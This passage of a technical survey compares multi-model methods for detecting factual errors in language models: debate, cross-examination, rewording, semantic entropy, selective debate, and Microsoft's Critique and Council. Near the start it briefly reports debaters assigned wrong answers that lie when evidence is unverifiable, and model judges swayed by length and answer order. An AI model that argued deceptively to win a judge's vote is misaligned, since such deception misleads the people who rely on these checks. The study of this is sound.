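| | Wynn and colleagues | Agarwal and Khanna | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The debaters, by vote | A separate run of a similar model | A separate model or person |
| Sides | Agents may switch | Fixed | Fixed |
| Instructions | The same for all agents | Only the false side is told to persuade | Nearly the same for both sides |
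| Chance to reply | Two exchanges | None | Three rounds |
| Evidence | None beyond the question | None that the judge can check | Quotations that a program verifies |

Debaters with fixed sides gain nothing by giving in, which removes the easy agreement that changed the vote on the Tarn Bridge. The models still sometimes conceded when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues reduced this tendency by choosing wrong answers that the story made plausible, but any remaining concessions would have helped the debater with the correct answer. By contrast, the persuasive agent in the TruthfulQA experiment had instructions never to express doubt.

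Judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not use verified quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did better when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, which suggests that, for a model judge in this setting, free argument on balance helped the wrong side.

Even these judges had clear biases. They preferred longer arguments, and some changed their decision when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident both before and after such a reversal. Judges also gave some credit to unverified quotations even when told not to trust them. The researchers limited the length of arguments and had the model judge assess every debate with the answers in both orders. Without such precautions, a judge might reward the qualities that misled agents in the other experiments. The judge's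 ability matters too, since GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates in which the judge can receive verified evidence. Without such evidence, they note, a debater could invent an alternative story in which its answer was correct. They add that what a model has learned in training may be hard to cite or verify. Most of the factual questions in the debate experiments depend on this kind of knowledge. The procedure did not require Agent C to produce any document, so the agent could claim that 1927 was well documented.

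## Checking one model's claims with another model

An agent in a debate doesn't have to support a date it gives, but a checking model can prompt for that support. The methods below don't retrieve documents, so they can find an error only if it leads to a contradiction among one model's statements or between two models' answers.

### Cross-examination

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) checks a model's claims with a method based on the questioning of witnesses in court. An examiner, which may be another model or the same one with a different prompt, reads a claim made by the examinee and writes questions about it. The examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, with a limit of five turns, before it replies "correct" or "incorrect". In 9% to 15% of examinations it gave neither verdict, and the program counted these as rejections.

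In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the original claim.

The tests used 1,000 questions from each of four sets that test stored knowledge. LAMA and PopQA contain questions about simple facts, such as where a place is, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google. Precision is the share of rejected claims that are false, and recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. The table gives both in percent, for a majority vote of three examinations. The share of true claims rejected is estimated from precision, recall and the examinee's accuracy.

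| Questions | ChatGPT examines itself: precision | Recall | True claims rejected | ChatGPT examines LLaMA-7B: precision | Recall | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 86.6 | 75.8 | 3 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 13 |
| TriviaQA | 84.5 | 80.8 | 4 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 20 |
| Natural Questions | 82.3 | 76.1 | 14 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 28 |
| PopQA | 87.0 | 84.0 | 15 | 88.3 | 77.4 | 31 |

Simpler methods missed far more errors. When the experimenters only asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, precision was similar (78% to 85%), but recall was only 18% to 36%. Telling it to answer "I don't know" when unsure raised recall to between 52% and 67% but lowered precision to between 49% and 70%. Cohen and colleagues combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$. Cross-examination scored 79 to 85 when ChatGPT examined itself, and the "I don't know" prompt scored 51 to 65.

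F1 can be high despite many false alarms when most claims are false. LLaMA got 75.1% of the PopQA questions wrong, so rejecting every claim would give an F1 of 85.8, higher than the 82.5 for cross-examination. Cross-examination was still more useful in practice because it kept about 70% of LLaMA's true claims, but wrongly rejecting the other 30% is a serious drawback.

It's also unclear how much the questioning contributes when the examiner is more accurate than the examinee. ChatGPT answered 45.6% of the PopQA questions correctly and LLaMA 24.9%, so ChatGPT may have recognised some false claims without LLaMA's answers. Asking ChatGPT directly whether each of LLaMA's claims was true would have been a useful comparison. The experiments in which a model examined itself avoid this problem because the examiner and examinee had learned the same facts.

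The evidence for follow-up questions is weaker than it looks. With GPT-3 on Natural Questions, a vote of three examinations with follow-ups scored an F1 of 78.0, a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, and the version without follow-ups scored 68.3. Cohen and colleagues take the drop from 78.0 to 68.3 as a sign that follow-ups are important. But unless the version without follow-ups also used three examinations, nearly all of that drop came from removing the vote.

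Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations to see why some failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also answered at least one question falsely. For example, one examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When the examiner asked how many there were, the examinee repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. These answers describe a cube, so they contain no contradiction for the examiner to find.

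Part of this consistency may come from the procedure, because the examinee can still read its claim while it answers. *IUQ* (2026) instead questions a model about each claim outside the text that contained it, then measures how far the answers contradict that claim and earlier ones. This should expose details the model added only to fit what it had already written, but it can't catch a falsehood the model has firmly learned.

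### Rewording the question and asking a second model

Repeating a question can also miss an error the model makes every time. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?" Over several runs, the model always answers no, naming 7 and 13, or 7 and 19, as divisors. The number is prime, so self-consistency would return the wrong answer with full agreement.

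One method has a model reword a question in up to ten ways, then discards any version that changes the meaning. The original model answers the reworded questions, and a second model answers both the original and the reworded ones. For example, GPT-3.5 wrongly says that 3691 is not a prime number, but answers correctly when asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself. The second model answers the original question correctly. Either of these correct answers casts doubt on GPT-3.5's first answer.

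The program can't just compare the words "yes" and "no". Answering no to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as answering yes to "Does 3691 have other factors?" A language model therefore compares each question together with its answer. If $P_0$ is the original question and answer, and $P_1,\dots,P_n$ are the pairs to compare with it, the disagreement score is

$$Z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C(P_0,P_i),$$

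where $C$ is 0 when two pairs mean the same thing and 1 when they don't. For 3691, repeating the question gives a score of 0, while the reworded questions and the second model each give 1. The final score adds the result from rewording to the second model's results, which the user can weight according to how reliable that model is.

Rewording doesn't detect an error that both models have learned, such as 1927 for the Tarn Bridge. They will probably repeat it in every version, so the score will be 0, as it would be for a true date. A high score also doesn't show which model is wrong.

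*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that sampling methods have particular trouble detecting errors on which the answers agree. Disagreement between answers scored 0.80 to 0.96 at detecting errors on which the answers varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 where they agreed, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper acknowledges that this comparison is partly circular, because it uses agreement both to sort the errors into groups and to detect them.

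### Measuring a detector

That scale is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that a detector flags against the share of right answers it flags, as the flagging threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

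Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right ones score 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The measure doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. For the same reason, a user can't tell from it how many of the flagged answers are right.

Zhang, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.994 for rewording on a set of questions about prime numbers, compared with 0.659 for repeating the question. But every number in the set is prime, so a model that answered yes to everything would detect every false "no" and never raise a false alarm. A second set, about US senators, has the opposite flaw, since the right answer is always no. These results show that rewording can break a model's habit of giving one answer, but not that the model can test whether a number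 is prime.

Their open-ended factual questions are a better test. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, people marked them, and each set had 250 examples.

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, same question repeated | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model, Falcon-7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Second model, Guanaco-33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5 reworded and Guanaco-33B | 0.870 | 0.772 |

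Rewording helped on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, while adding Guanaco as a second model brought further improvement only on HotpotQA. On a set of false answers about senators, rewording alone detected 97.0%, but adding Guanaco lowered detection to 85.6% because Guanaco often declined to answer. Adding a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore make detection worse.

More recent methods group answers by meaning and measure their spread, called semantic entropy. If a share $p_k$ of the answers has meaning $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies this to answers from several models. Suppose one model answers "1927" five times and another answers "1931" five times. Each model's answers have an entropy of 0, but the ten answers together have an entropy of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, which reveals the conflict.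 The paper reports that many combinations of models did substantially better than the single-model version.

Small tests are unreliable for ranking these detectors. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), single-model semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.688 on medical questions. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of small compressed models, tested the same model family on 200 TriviaQA questions and got 0.691, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.499 to 0.859. Simply counting the words that sampled answers had in common scored 0.836. A cross-model method's advantage of a few hundredths may therefore disappear in another test.

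A second model doesn't have to write an answer of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), it reads the first model's answer and calculates how improbable each token is. With $n$ tokens, and $q_t$ the probability the second model gives to token $t$, the usual measure of this surprise is the perplexity

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log q_t\right).$$

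A high value flags the answer as a likely error, but a rare, correct name can also be improbable, and a popular misconception may be probable.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead trains small detectors to recognise invented content from a model's internal activity. Detectors trained on one model's text were nearly as good on text from other models, with scores usually within 0.02 to 0.04. The method requires access to the internals of the checking model, but not of the model that wrote the text.

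### Calling the second model only when the first is unsure

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) began by testing how much a second model can add to hallucination detection. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to make the best possible use of agreement among one model's answers. Existing methods performed almost as well as this network, so better formulas for measuring self-consistency could add little. Detection improved when the network could also compare the answers with a second model's, even in some cases where the second model was weaker.

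Their practical method samples ten answers from the original model and measures how much they disagree on average. The program accepts the answer if this score is below a lower threshold and rejects it if the score is above an upper threshold. The second model writes ten answers of its own only when the score falls between the thresholds, and the program then decides based on how much the two sets disagree.

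With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest gain in AUROC averaged about 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Getting 70% of that gain required calling the second model on 40% to 49% of questions, and getting 95% required calling it on 72% to 87%. This saves some computation, but Xue and colleagues are generous in describing it as high performance with very little computation. If the original model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, calling the second model on 40% of questions still adds about four times the original computation.

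The method also misses errors that the first model makes consistently, the cases where a second model could help most. GPT-3.5's repeated "no" about 3691 would have a disagreement score of 0, so the program would accept it without consulting the second model. Such errors may be one reason why getting most of the gain took so many calls.

### Withholding an answer

The program can also withhold an answer when its disagreement score is above a threshold, instead of trying to repair it. Coverage is the share of questions the program still answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the program withholds the 30 with the highest disagreement, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right. Coverage is then 70%, and risk falls from 30% to 10/70, or 14%, but the user doesn't receive the 10 correct answers that were withheld.

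Xue and colleagues measure this trade-off with AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve. It summarises how accurate the remaining answers are as the program withholds more or fewer answers. Unlike AUROC, it also rises when the original model answers more accurately, so comparing it across different models can mislead.

Developers can instead train a model to decline questions it can't answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares this approach with withholding answers that get a low score from an outside confidence measure, when both methods answer the same share of questions. On average, the trained model was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than the strongest confidence score was, and its remaining lead came from giving better answers. An outside score also lets the user change the threshold without retraining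 the model, for example to be stricter about drug doses than about film titles.

### Learning which answer to trust

All of these methods apply a fixed rule to agreement, but how strongly agreement indicates accuracy varies by model and subject. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a separate program to estimate the chance that each model's answer was right. The estimate used how similar the answers were, how they clustered, how confident each model was, how highly another model rated the reasoning, and how accurate each model had been on that kind of question. The method chose the answer with the highest estimate, so it could select one model's answer over an answer that two others shared.

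The three models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent on 200 test questions per set. ARC consists of school science questions.

| Method | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.8 | 38.7 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| Best single model | 62.5 | 41.8 | 73.2 | 45.1 |
| Learned trust | 68.2 | 46.7 | 76.0 | 50.1 |

Removing the information about agreement lowered the average accuracy of a simpler version by 5.1 points, and removing confidence and past accuracy lowered it by 3.8. The learned estimates were also better calibrated than those of the best single model. Among answers given with 80% to 90% confidence, about 65% of the single model's were right, compared with 78% of the learned method's.

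These results need independent confirmation because the paper contains inconsistencies. Kallem describes drawing 1,000 separate questions from TruthfulQA, which has only 817. In one case study, most models repeat a myth about vaccines while two others answer cautiously, which is impossible with only three models. The training also used several hundred labelled questions from each of the same four sets, so the program may have learned patterns that wouldn't hold for a new kind of question.

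### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single score for the whole text isn't very useful. A program can instead split the answer into claims and compare each one with what other models wrote about the same subject. Each of the other texts may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, present a system of this kind called Finch-Zk. It splits the answer into sentences and collects ten other responses, drawn from four models and several wordings of the prompt. A judge model compares every sentence with every response. If $c$ responses contradict a sentence, $a$ support it and $n$ leave the matter out, its score is

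$$\frac{4c+0.5n}{4c+2a+n}.$$

The system counts a sentence as accurate if it scores 0.33 or less and as a contradiction if it scores 0.67 or more. It tries to correct every sentence that scores above 0.33.

Suppose a model writes a four-sentence biography of Ellen Marsh, an imaginary engineer. Each sentence contains one claim, and four other responses are available for comparison.

| Claim | True? | Support | Contradict | Silent | Score |
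|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She designed the Tarn Bridge | Yes | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She studied in Leeds | No, in Glasgow | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Her bridge opened in 1927 | No, in 1931 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She won a medal in 1934 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.50 |

The check flags the false claim about Leeds, which the system can correct if the other responses name Glasgow. It misses the false opening date because all the models share that error, and it flags the medal, which is true but obscure. If the program deletes both flagged claims, the biography is left with one true claim and one false one, so it is no more accurate than before and has lost a true fact.

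Other rules treat contradiction and silence differently. *EdgeJury* (2026) marks a claim as contradicted if any response disagrees with it, consistent if at least three support it and none disagrees, and uncertain otherwise. It would mark the medal claim as uncertain. Because it labels claims without changing the text, a false alarm makes the reader less confident in a true statement but doesn't remove it.

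Claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts are difficult to handle because many of them are errors. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which compares long answers with retrieved evidence, finds that false or doubtful claims more often lack support than directly contradict the evidence. Direct contradictions, such as two different birth years, are more common in biographies. Deleting every unsupported claim would therefore remove many fabrications, but it would also remove claims that are true but obscure.

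Goel, Schwartz and Qi demonstrate their system on a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The system flags the claim that he earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and changes the university to Brandeis. It passes a sentence that lists MIT among the places he worked, but the final rewrite lists SRI International instead, so the check may have missed an error. The rewrite also adds new material, including his birthday and several more awards, and each addition could introduce a false claim.

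They measured detection on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT responses in which people had marked each segment as true or false. It covers general knowledge, science and writing, but nearly half of the responses are reasoning or mathematics. The table gives percentages for individual sentences, except for F1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges each sentence directly | 64.0 | 24.4 | 35.4 |
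| SelfCheckGPT, repeated answers from one model | 41.2 | 54.1 | 46.8 |
| Finch-Zk | 45.8 | 53.1 | 49.2 |
| Finch-Zk with all samples from one model | 43.2 | 55.3 | 48.5 |
| Finch-Zk with Claude 4 Sonnet as judge | 41.5 | 86.7 | 56.1 |

More than half of the sentences that Finch-Zk flagged were true. Its other published scores imply that about 177 in every 1,000 sentences were false. Finch-Zk would catch about 94 of those and wrongly flag about 111 true sentences, or 13.5% of the true ones. With Claude 4 Sonnet as judge, it would catch about 153 false sentences but flag more than 200 true ones.

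Using several models to produce the samples added only 0.7 points of F1 for individual sentences, though it added 3.1 for whole responses. Changing the judge and having it assess all the sentences in one call made a much larger difference. A strong judge may detect errors using information from its training, even though it is instructed only to compare two texts, so this larger gain isn't clear evidence that comparing models' answers helps.

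The correction test used the 198 hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8%, a gain of eight questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 68.2% to 76.8%, a gain of seventeen. A vote across the different models scored 71.2% and 73.7% in the same two comparisons. Claude's score stayed at 71.7% when every sample came from Claude, so the other models seem to help, though a gap of eight questions could be partly luck. With the full set of samples, checking and correcting an answer cost about 40 times as much as writing it.

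Goel, Schwartz and Qi's ratings of whole responses are less convincing. A language model judge that could read the reference explanations rated 90.9% of Llama's revised responses as accurate, although only 76.8% chose the right option. Unless the program misread many of the choices, the judge accepted many responses that reached the wrong answer. In a separate test on 50 questions, people preferred the revised response 84% of the time. The revisions were about 50% longer, so people may have preferred them partly for the added detail.

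False alarms do the most harm when the original text is already mostly accurate. Suppose a check catches 80% of false claims and flags 20% of true ones. If half the claims are false, 80% of its flags are right. If only 5% are false, it flags 4 false claims and 19 true ones in every 100, so deleting everything it flags would remove far more true claims than false ones. As models improve, the same check will flag more true claims for each false one it catches, unless the user raises its threshold.

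*Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) aims to limit the probability that a final answer contains any unsupported claim. It measures how well responses from a mixed team of models support each claim, then uses a threshold to decide whether to accept the claim, check it further or drop it. This guarantee is much stricter than a limit on the error rate per claim, since an answer with 20 independent claims that are each 98% reliable has only a 67% chance of being entirely correct. But it doesn't limit how many true claims the system removes, so deleting every claim would satisfy it.

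## Cost, selective use and commercial products

Debate costs more than a vote because agents read one another's answers as well as write their own. Holding a debate only when the first answers look unreliable can save money. Microsoft's commercial tools use simpler arrangements, in which one model reviews another's report or the user compares two reports.

### Counting calls and tokens

A vote among five agents takes five calls to the model. If the same agents then revise their answers twice, each makes three calls, so the debate takes 15. The revision calls are also more expensive, because each agent has to read all five answers along with the question.

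Suppose the question and instructions take up $q$ tokens and each answer $a$ tokens. With $n$ agents and $R$ revisions, the agents write $n(R+1)a$ tokens. For each revision, every agent reads the question, its own last answer and the $n-1$ others, so altogether the agents read

$$n(R+1)q+Rn^2a$$

tokens. The last term contains $n^2$ because doubling the team doubles both the number of readers and the number of answers each one reads. The table uses a 100-token question and 300-token answers, at a price of $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written.

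| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 100 | 300 | $0.002 |
| Vote of five | 5 | 500 | 1,500 | $0.010 |
| Debate of five, two revisions | 15 | 16,500 | 4,500 | $0.060 |
| Vote of ten | 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | $0.020 |
| Debate of ten, two revisions | 30 | 63,000 | 9,000 | $0.180 |

The five-agent debate makes three times as many calls as the five-agent vote but costs six times as much. Doubling the number of agents doubles the cost of the vote and triples the cost of the debate. If each agent's conversation keeps all the earlier messages, as in Du and colleagues' procedure, the five agents read 24,000 tokens instead of 16,500. Debate is also slower, because a debate with two revisions has three stages that must run in sequence, while the calls in a vote can all run at once.

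Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, measured token use on 500 competition mathematics problems. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, a single answer used about 700 tokens per problem and was right on 80.0% of them; a vote among seven answers used 5,200 tokens and was right on 86.4%; and a debate among three agents used 11,800 tokens and was right on 74.8%. Debate therefore used about 17 times as many tokens as a single answer and was less accurate. With GPT-4.1-mini, the vote and the debate were both right on 73.8% of the problems, but the debate again used more than twice as many tokens.

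When a question comes with long documents, rereading them accounts for most of the cost. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* estimates costs for MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The passages take up about 2,000 tokens, while a typical single answer from Llama 3.1 8B is nine tokens long. One answer costs $0.00044, a vote of three $0.00133 and a seven-call debate $0.00319, so the cost on this dataset is roughly proportional to the number of calls.

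### Debating only the doubtful questions

If the first answers to a question cost $c$ and debating it adds $d$, then debating a share $s$ of the questions costs $c+sd$ per question on average. The value of $c$ depends on how the program decides which questions to debate. Checking for disagreement takes at least two answers to every question, while a confidence score takes only one.

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) skips the debate if the first agent's answer has a confidence score above a threshold. The score is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Otherwise, two more agents answer, and all three then revise after reading one another's answers and confidence scores. A question takes one model call without a debate and six with one.

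The table shows percentage accuracy on 229 StrategyQA questions, which have yes-or-no answers and require the model to work out the steps itself. The last column gives the average number of calls per question for selective debate. Full debate always takes six calls and self-consistency nine.

| Model | One answer | Self-consistency | Full debate | Selective debate | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
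| Llama-3.1 8B | 70.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 2.53 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 1.92 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 80.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 2.64 |

Selective debate clearly saves calls, but the evidence that it improves accuracy is weak. Each score has a standard error of about three points, and with Llama-3.1 8B, selective debate got only one more question right than a single answer did. With Llama-3.3 70B, it got five more right, but its average of 1.07 calls means that only about three of the 229 questions went to debate. Three debates can't correct five answers, so something else, perhaps a difference in prompts, must explain part of that gain.

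Eo and colleagues also appear to have chosen the confidence threshold using the test questions, which would make their method look better than it is. They report running the models at a temperature of zero. If they also used that setting for self-consistency, its nine answers would have been nearly identical, and a vote among them could add little.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole response can also hide a low probability for the word that matters. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens about the Tarn Bridge, giving 49 of them a probability of 0.95 and the year a probability of 0.3. The average is 0.937, so the program would accept the answer even with a threshold of 0.9.

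Yoa and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at the tokens of the final answer. Their program brings in another agent if any of these tokens has a probability below a threshold, or if the model's probabilities at any of them are too spread out. That agent criticises the answer and the first agent revises it. If the first agent's uncertainty is still too high, another agent offers support. Because the first agent receives a response from only one other agent at a time, the amount of text it reads doesn't grow with the size of the team.

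On the 500 mathematics problems, this method got 87.2% right with Gemini 2.0 Flash and used about 1,100 tokens per problem, roughly a fifth of what the vote of seven used. It beat the vote by only four problems, and its score ranged from 86.6% to 87.2% when the order of the helpers changed at random, so the two were about equally accurate. Matching the vote with so many fewer tokens would still be useful.

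Yoa and colleagues prove that selective debate raises accuracy over a single answer by at least $P\rho\delta$. $P$ is the share of questions on which the first agent is unsure, $\rho$ is the chance that a helper then supplies a right answer, and $\delta$ is how much that raises the first agent's accuracy. If these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, accuracy rises by at least three percentage points. But the proof assumes that the first agent does no worse than it would alone when no helper has the right answer. An agent that gives up right answers too easily, as many did in Wynn and colleagues' debates, would break this assumption.

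Confident errors are a more basic problem. Among 2,000 answers from the two models, 50.9% of those whose least probable token had a probability below 0.5 were right, compared with 85.5% of those where it was at least 0.99. Confidence therefore helps predict accuracy, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and a program that skips debate on confident answers will not correct these errors.

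### Where debate is safe and where it helps

Disagreement among the first answers has a similar weakness, which *Statistical Scouting* examines. It compares a vote of three with a debate in which two agents answer, rebut each other and make closing statements before a moderator decides. Both methods were limited to 960 output tokens per question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, and the main test used 300 MuSiQue questions.

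The table sorts the questions by how far the three votes agreed. The counts of right and wrong votes follow from the published percentages.

| Model and first answers | Questions | Wrong votes that debate corrected | Right votes that debate reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all agree | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |
| Llama, two agree | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| Llama, all differ | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
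| Ministral, all agree | 98 | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Ministral, two agree | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Ministral, all differ | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

With both models, debate corrects more votes than it spoils when all three answers differ. The paper therefore describes strong disagreement as a sign that debate is safe. But debate spoils few votes in these cases mainly because few were right to begin with. With Ministral, it reversed half of the right ones.

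Disagreement among the first answers is also almost no help in predicting which wrong votes a debate can correct. With Llama, debate corrected about a quarter of wrong votes, however much the first answers agreed. Of its 47 corrections, 31 came when at least two answers matched, including 17 when all three did. (The paper's abstract gives 66% as the share of helpful debates that followed unanimous votes, but that figure also includes two-to-one votes.) A program that debates only when all the answers differ will miss the cases where some answers match, but debating every question will turn about as many right votes wrong as it corrects.

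Always using the better of the two methods, voting or debate, scored 43.7% with Llama and 49.0% with Ministral. Choosing perfectly between them on each question would have scored 56.0% and 58.0%. Debating only when all three answers differed scored 45.0% and 50.7%, an improvement of less than a fifth of the possible gain that could be due to chance. More complex rules, which also used the length of the question and its passages, did no better.

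The saving from this selective method is also smaller than the paper estimates. Its figures are 3.6 calls per question and $16.19 for 10,000 questions. But three first answers to every question, plus a seven-call debate on a quarter of them, average about 4.7 calls per question. Adding the cost of those debates to the $13.26 for voting gives about $21, compared with $31.94 for debating every question.

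Debate may also have corrected some answers because the model wrote more. Both methods had the same limit, but Llama typically wrote 26 tokens per question in a vote and 518 in a debate. In other experiments, agents that revised alone often improved as much as agents that debated, so a fairer test would compare debate with a single agent that writes at similar length.

For each of the 127 unanimous votes, *Statistical Scouting* also asked Llama to give one reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. Llama changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that were right, so its decisions didn't help in choosing which questions to debate. It may have been too agreeable, or it may have treated the request for a fault as an instruction to change the answer.

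### Microsoft's Critique and Council

Microsoft sells Researcher as part of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The tool searches the web and a user's work documents, then writes a report. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced two features that use models from more than one company, in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026).

In the first, Critique, OpenAI's GPT plans the research, searches for sources and writes a draft. Anthropic's Claude then reviews and improves the draft, with instructions to favour reputable sources, fill gaps and make sure that every key claim has a precise citation. GPT doesn't reply to the review, so this is cross-model checking rather than debate. It avoids the gradual drift towards agreement seen in debates, but the description includes no further check on what Claude adds or removes.

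The reviewer also has an advantage over the checkers in the closed-book experiments, because the draft cites documents. If GPT and Claude had both learned the wrong opening date for the Tarn Bridge, they could still correct it using a reliable source. But a citation helps only if the source is right and supports the claim.

Council, also called Model Council, has GPT and Claude research the same question separately and write a full report each. A judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. According to Microsoft's help page, the user keeps both reports and can choose between them or combine them. Keeping both makes sense because two differing answers have no majority. It also preserves a correct minority view that a vote would discard, though the user has to work out which report is right. Council probably uses more computation than Critique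 because it runs the whole search twice.

According to the launch post, Critique would be the default when users left model selection on automatic. But according to Microsoft's help page, users have to select it from a menu, and it is available only to members of Frontier, a preview programme.

### What Microsoft's test isolates

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a benchmark for research tools. Researchers from the search company Perplexity and from universities created the benchmark, which contains 100 tasks in ten areas, including medicine, law and technology, based on anonymised requests from real users. Microsoft ran each task five times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the reports for factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations, using a list of criteria for each task.

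gauravanand reports two comparisons, which are easy to confuse. In the first, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced DRACO. The standard error was 1.9, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In the second, Microsoft compared Critique with its own Researcher running on a single model. Critique gained 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The 2.58 points are therefore not part of the 7.0-point lead over Perplexity.

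| Comparison | Search system | Extra review | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and Perplexity Deep Research | Different | Only in Critique | Only in Critique |
| Critique and single-model Researcher | Probably the same | Only in Critique | Only in Critique |
| Review by Claude and review by GPT | Would be the same | Would be in both | Would be the only difference |

Critique's lead over Perplexity is weak evidence for the value of a second model, because the two products also search differently. The version of Perplexity Deep Research in the comparison ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and Microsoft's figures imply that it scored about 50.4. According to the Think Intelligence newsletter *Microsoft pits GPT against Claude in bold new Copilot feature*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.7 on its own. If the two scores are comparable, running the model inside Perplexity's system raised its score by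 nearly eight points, slightly more than Critique's lead.

The choice of judge could also have affected the comparison. GPT-5.2 graded a report drafted by a GPT model against one from a system running on Claude, and Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose answers resemble their own. Microsoft chose GPT-5.2 because it was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, but a strict judge can still have this bias.

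The comparison with single-model Researcher is more useful. It shows that adding a review by Claude improved the reports by DRACO's criteria, and that the improvement in factual accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. But the review adds both a second pass and a second model. Testing whether Claude in particular helps would require having GPT review its own draft with the same instructions and access to sources, and the post reports no such test. GPT might do nearly as well, since much of the review consists of finding missing citations and gaps in coverage, which doesn't require the reviewer to have learned different facts.

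Factual accuracy improved least of the three dimensions for which Microsoft gives figures. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten areas. The exceptions were academic questions and "Needle-in-a-Haystack", which presumably tests whether a tool can find a hard-to-find fact. Microsoft points to the high variance of both, so these results don't show that Critique fails there, but they leave its value least certain in what may be the category closest to looking up a fact.

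These are Microsoft's results for its own product. An independent test could go further by having people check each claim against sources before and after the review. That would show how many false and true claims the reviewer removed and how many new errors it introduced.

### Perplexity's Model Council and Grok 4.20

Perplexity launched a feature called Model Council in February 2026. It sends a question to several models at once, and another model combines their answers into one and points out where they disagree. A single combined answer takes less time to read than two full reports, but it relies more on the model that writes it. If that model has learned the same wrong date as one of the others, it may choose that date when the answers disagree.

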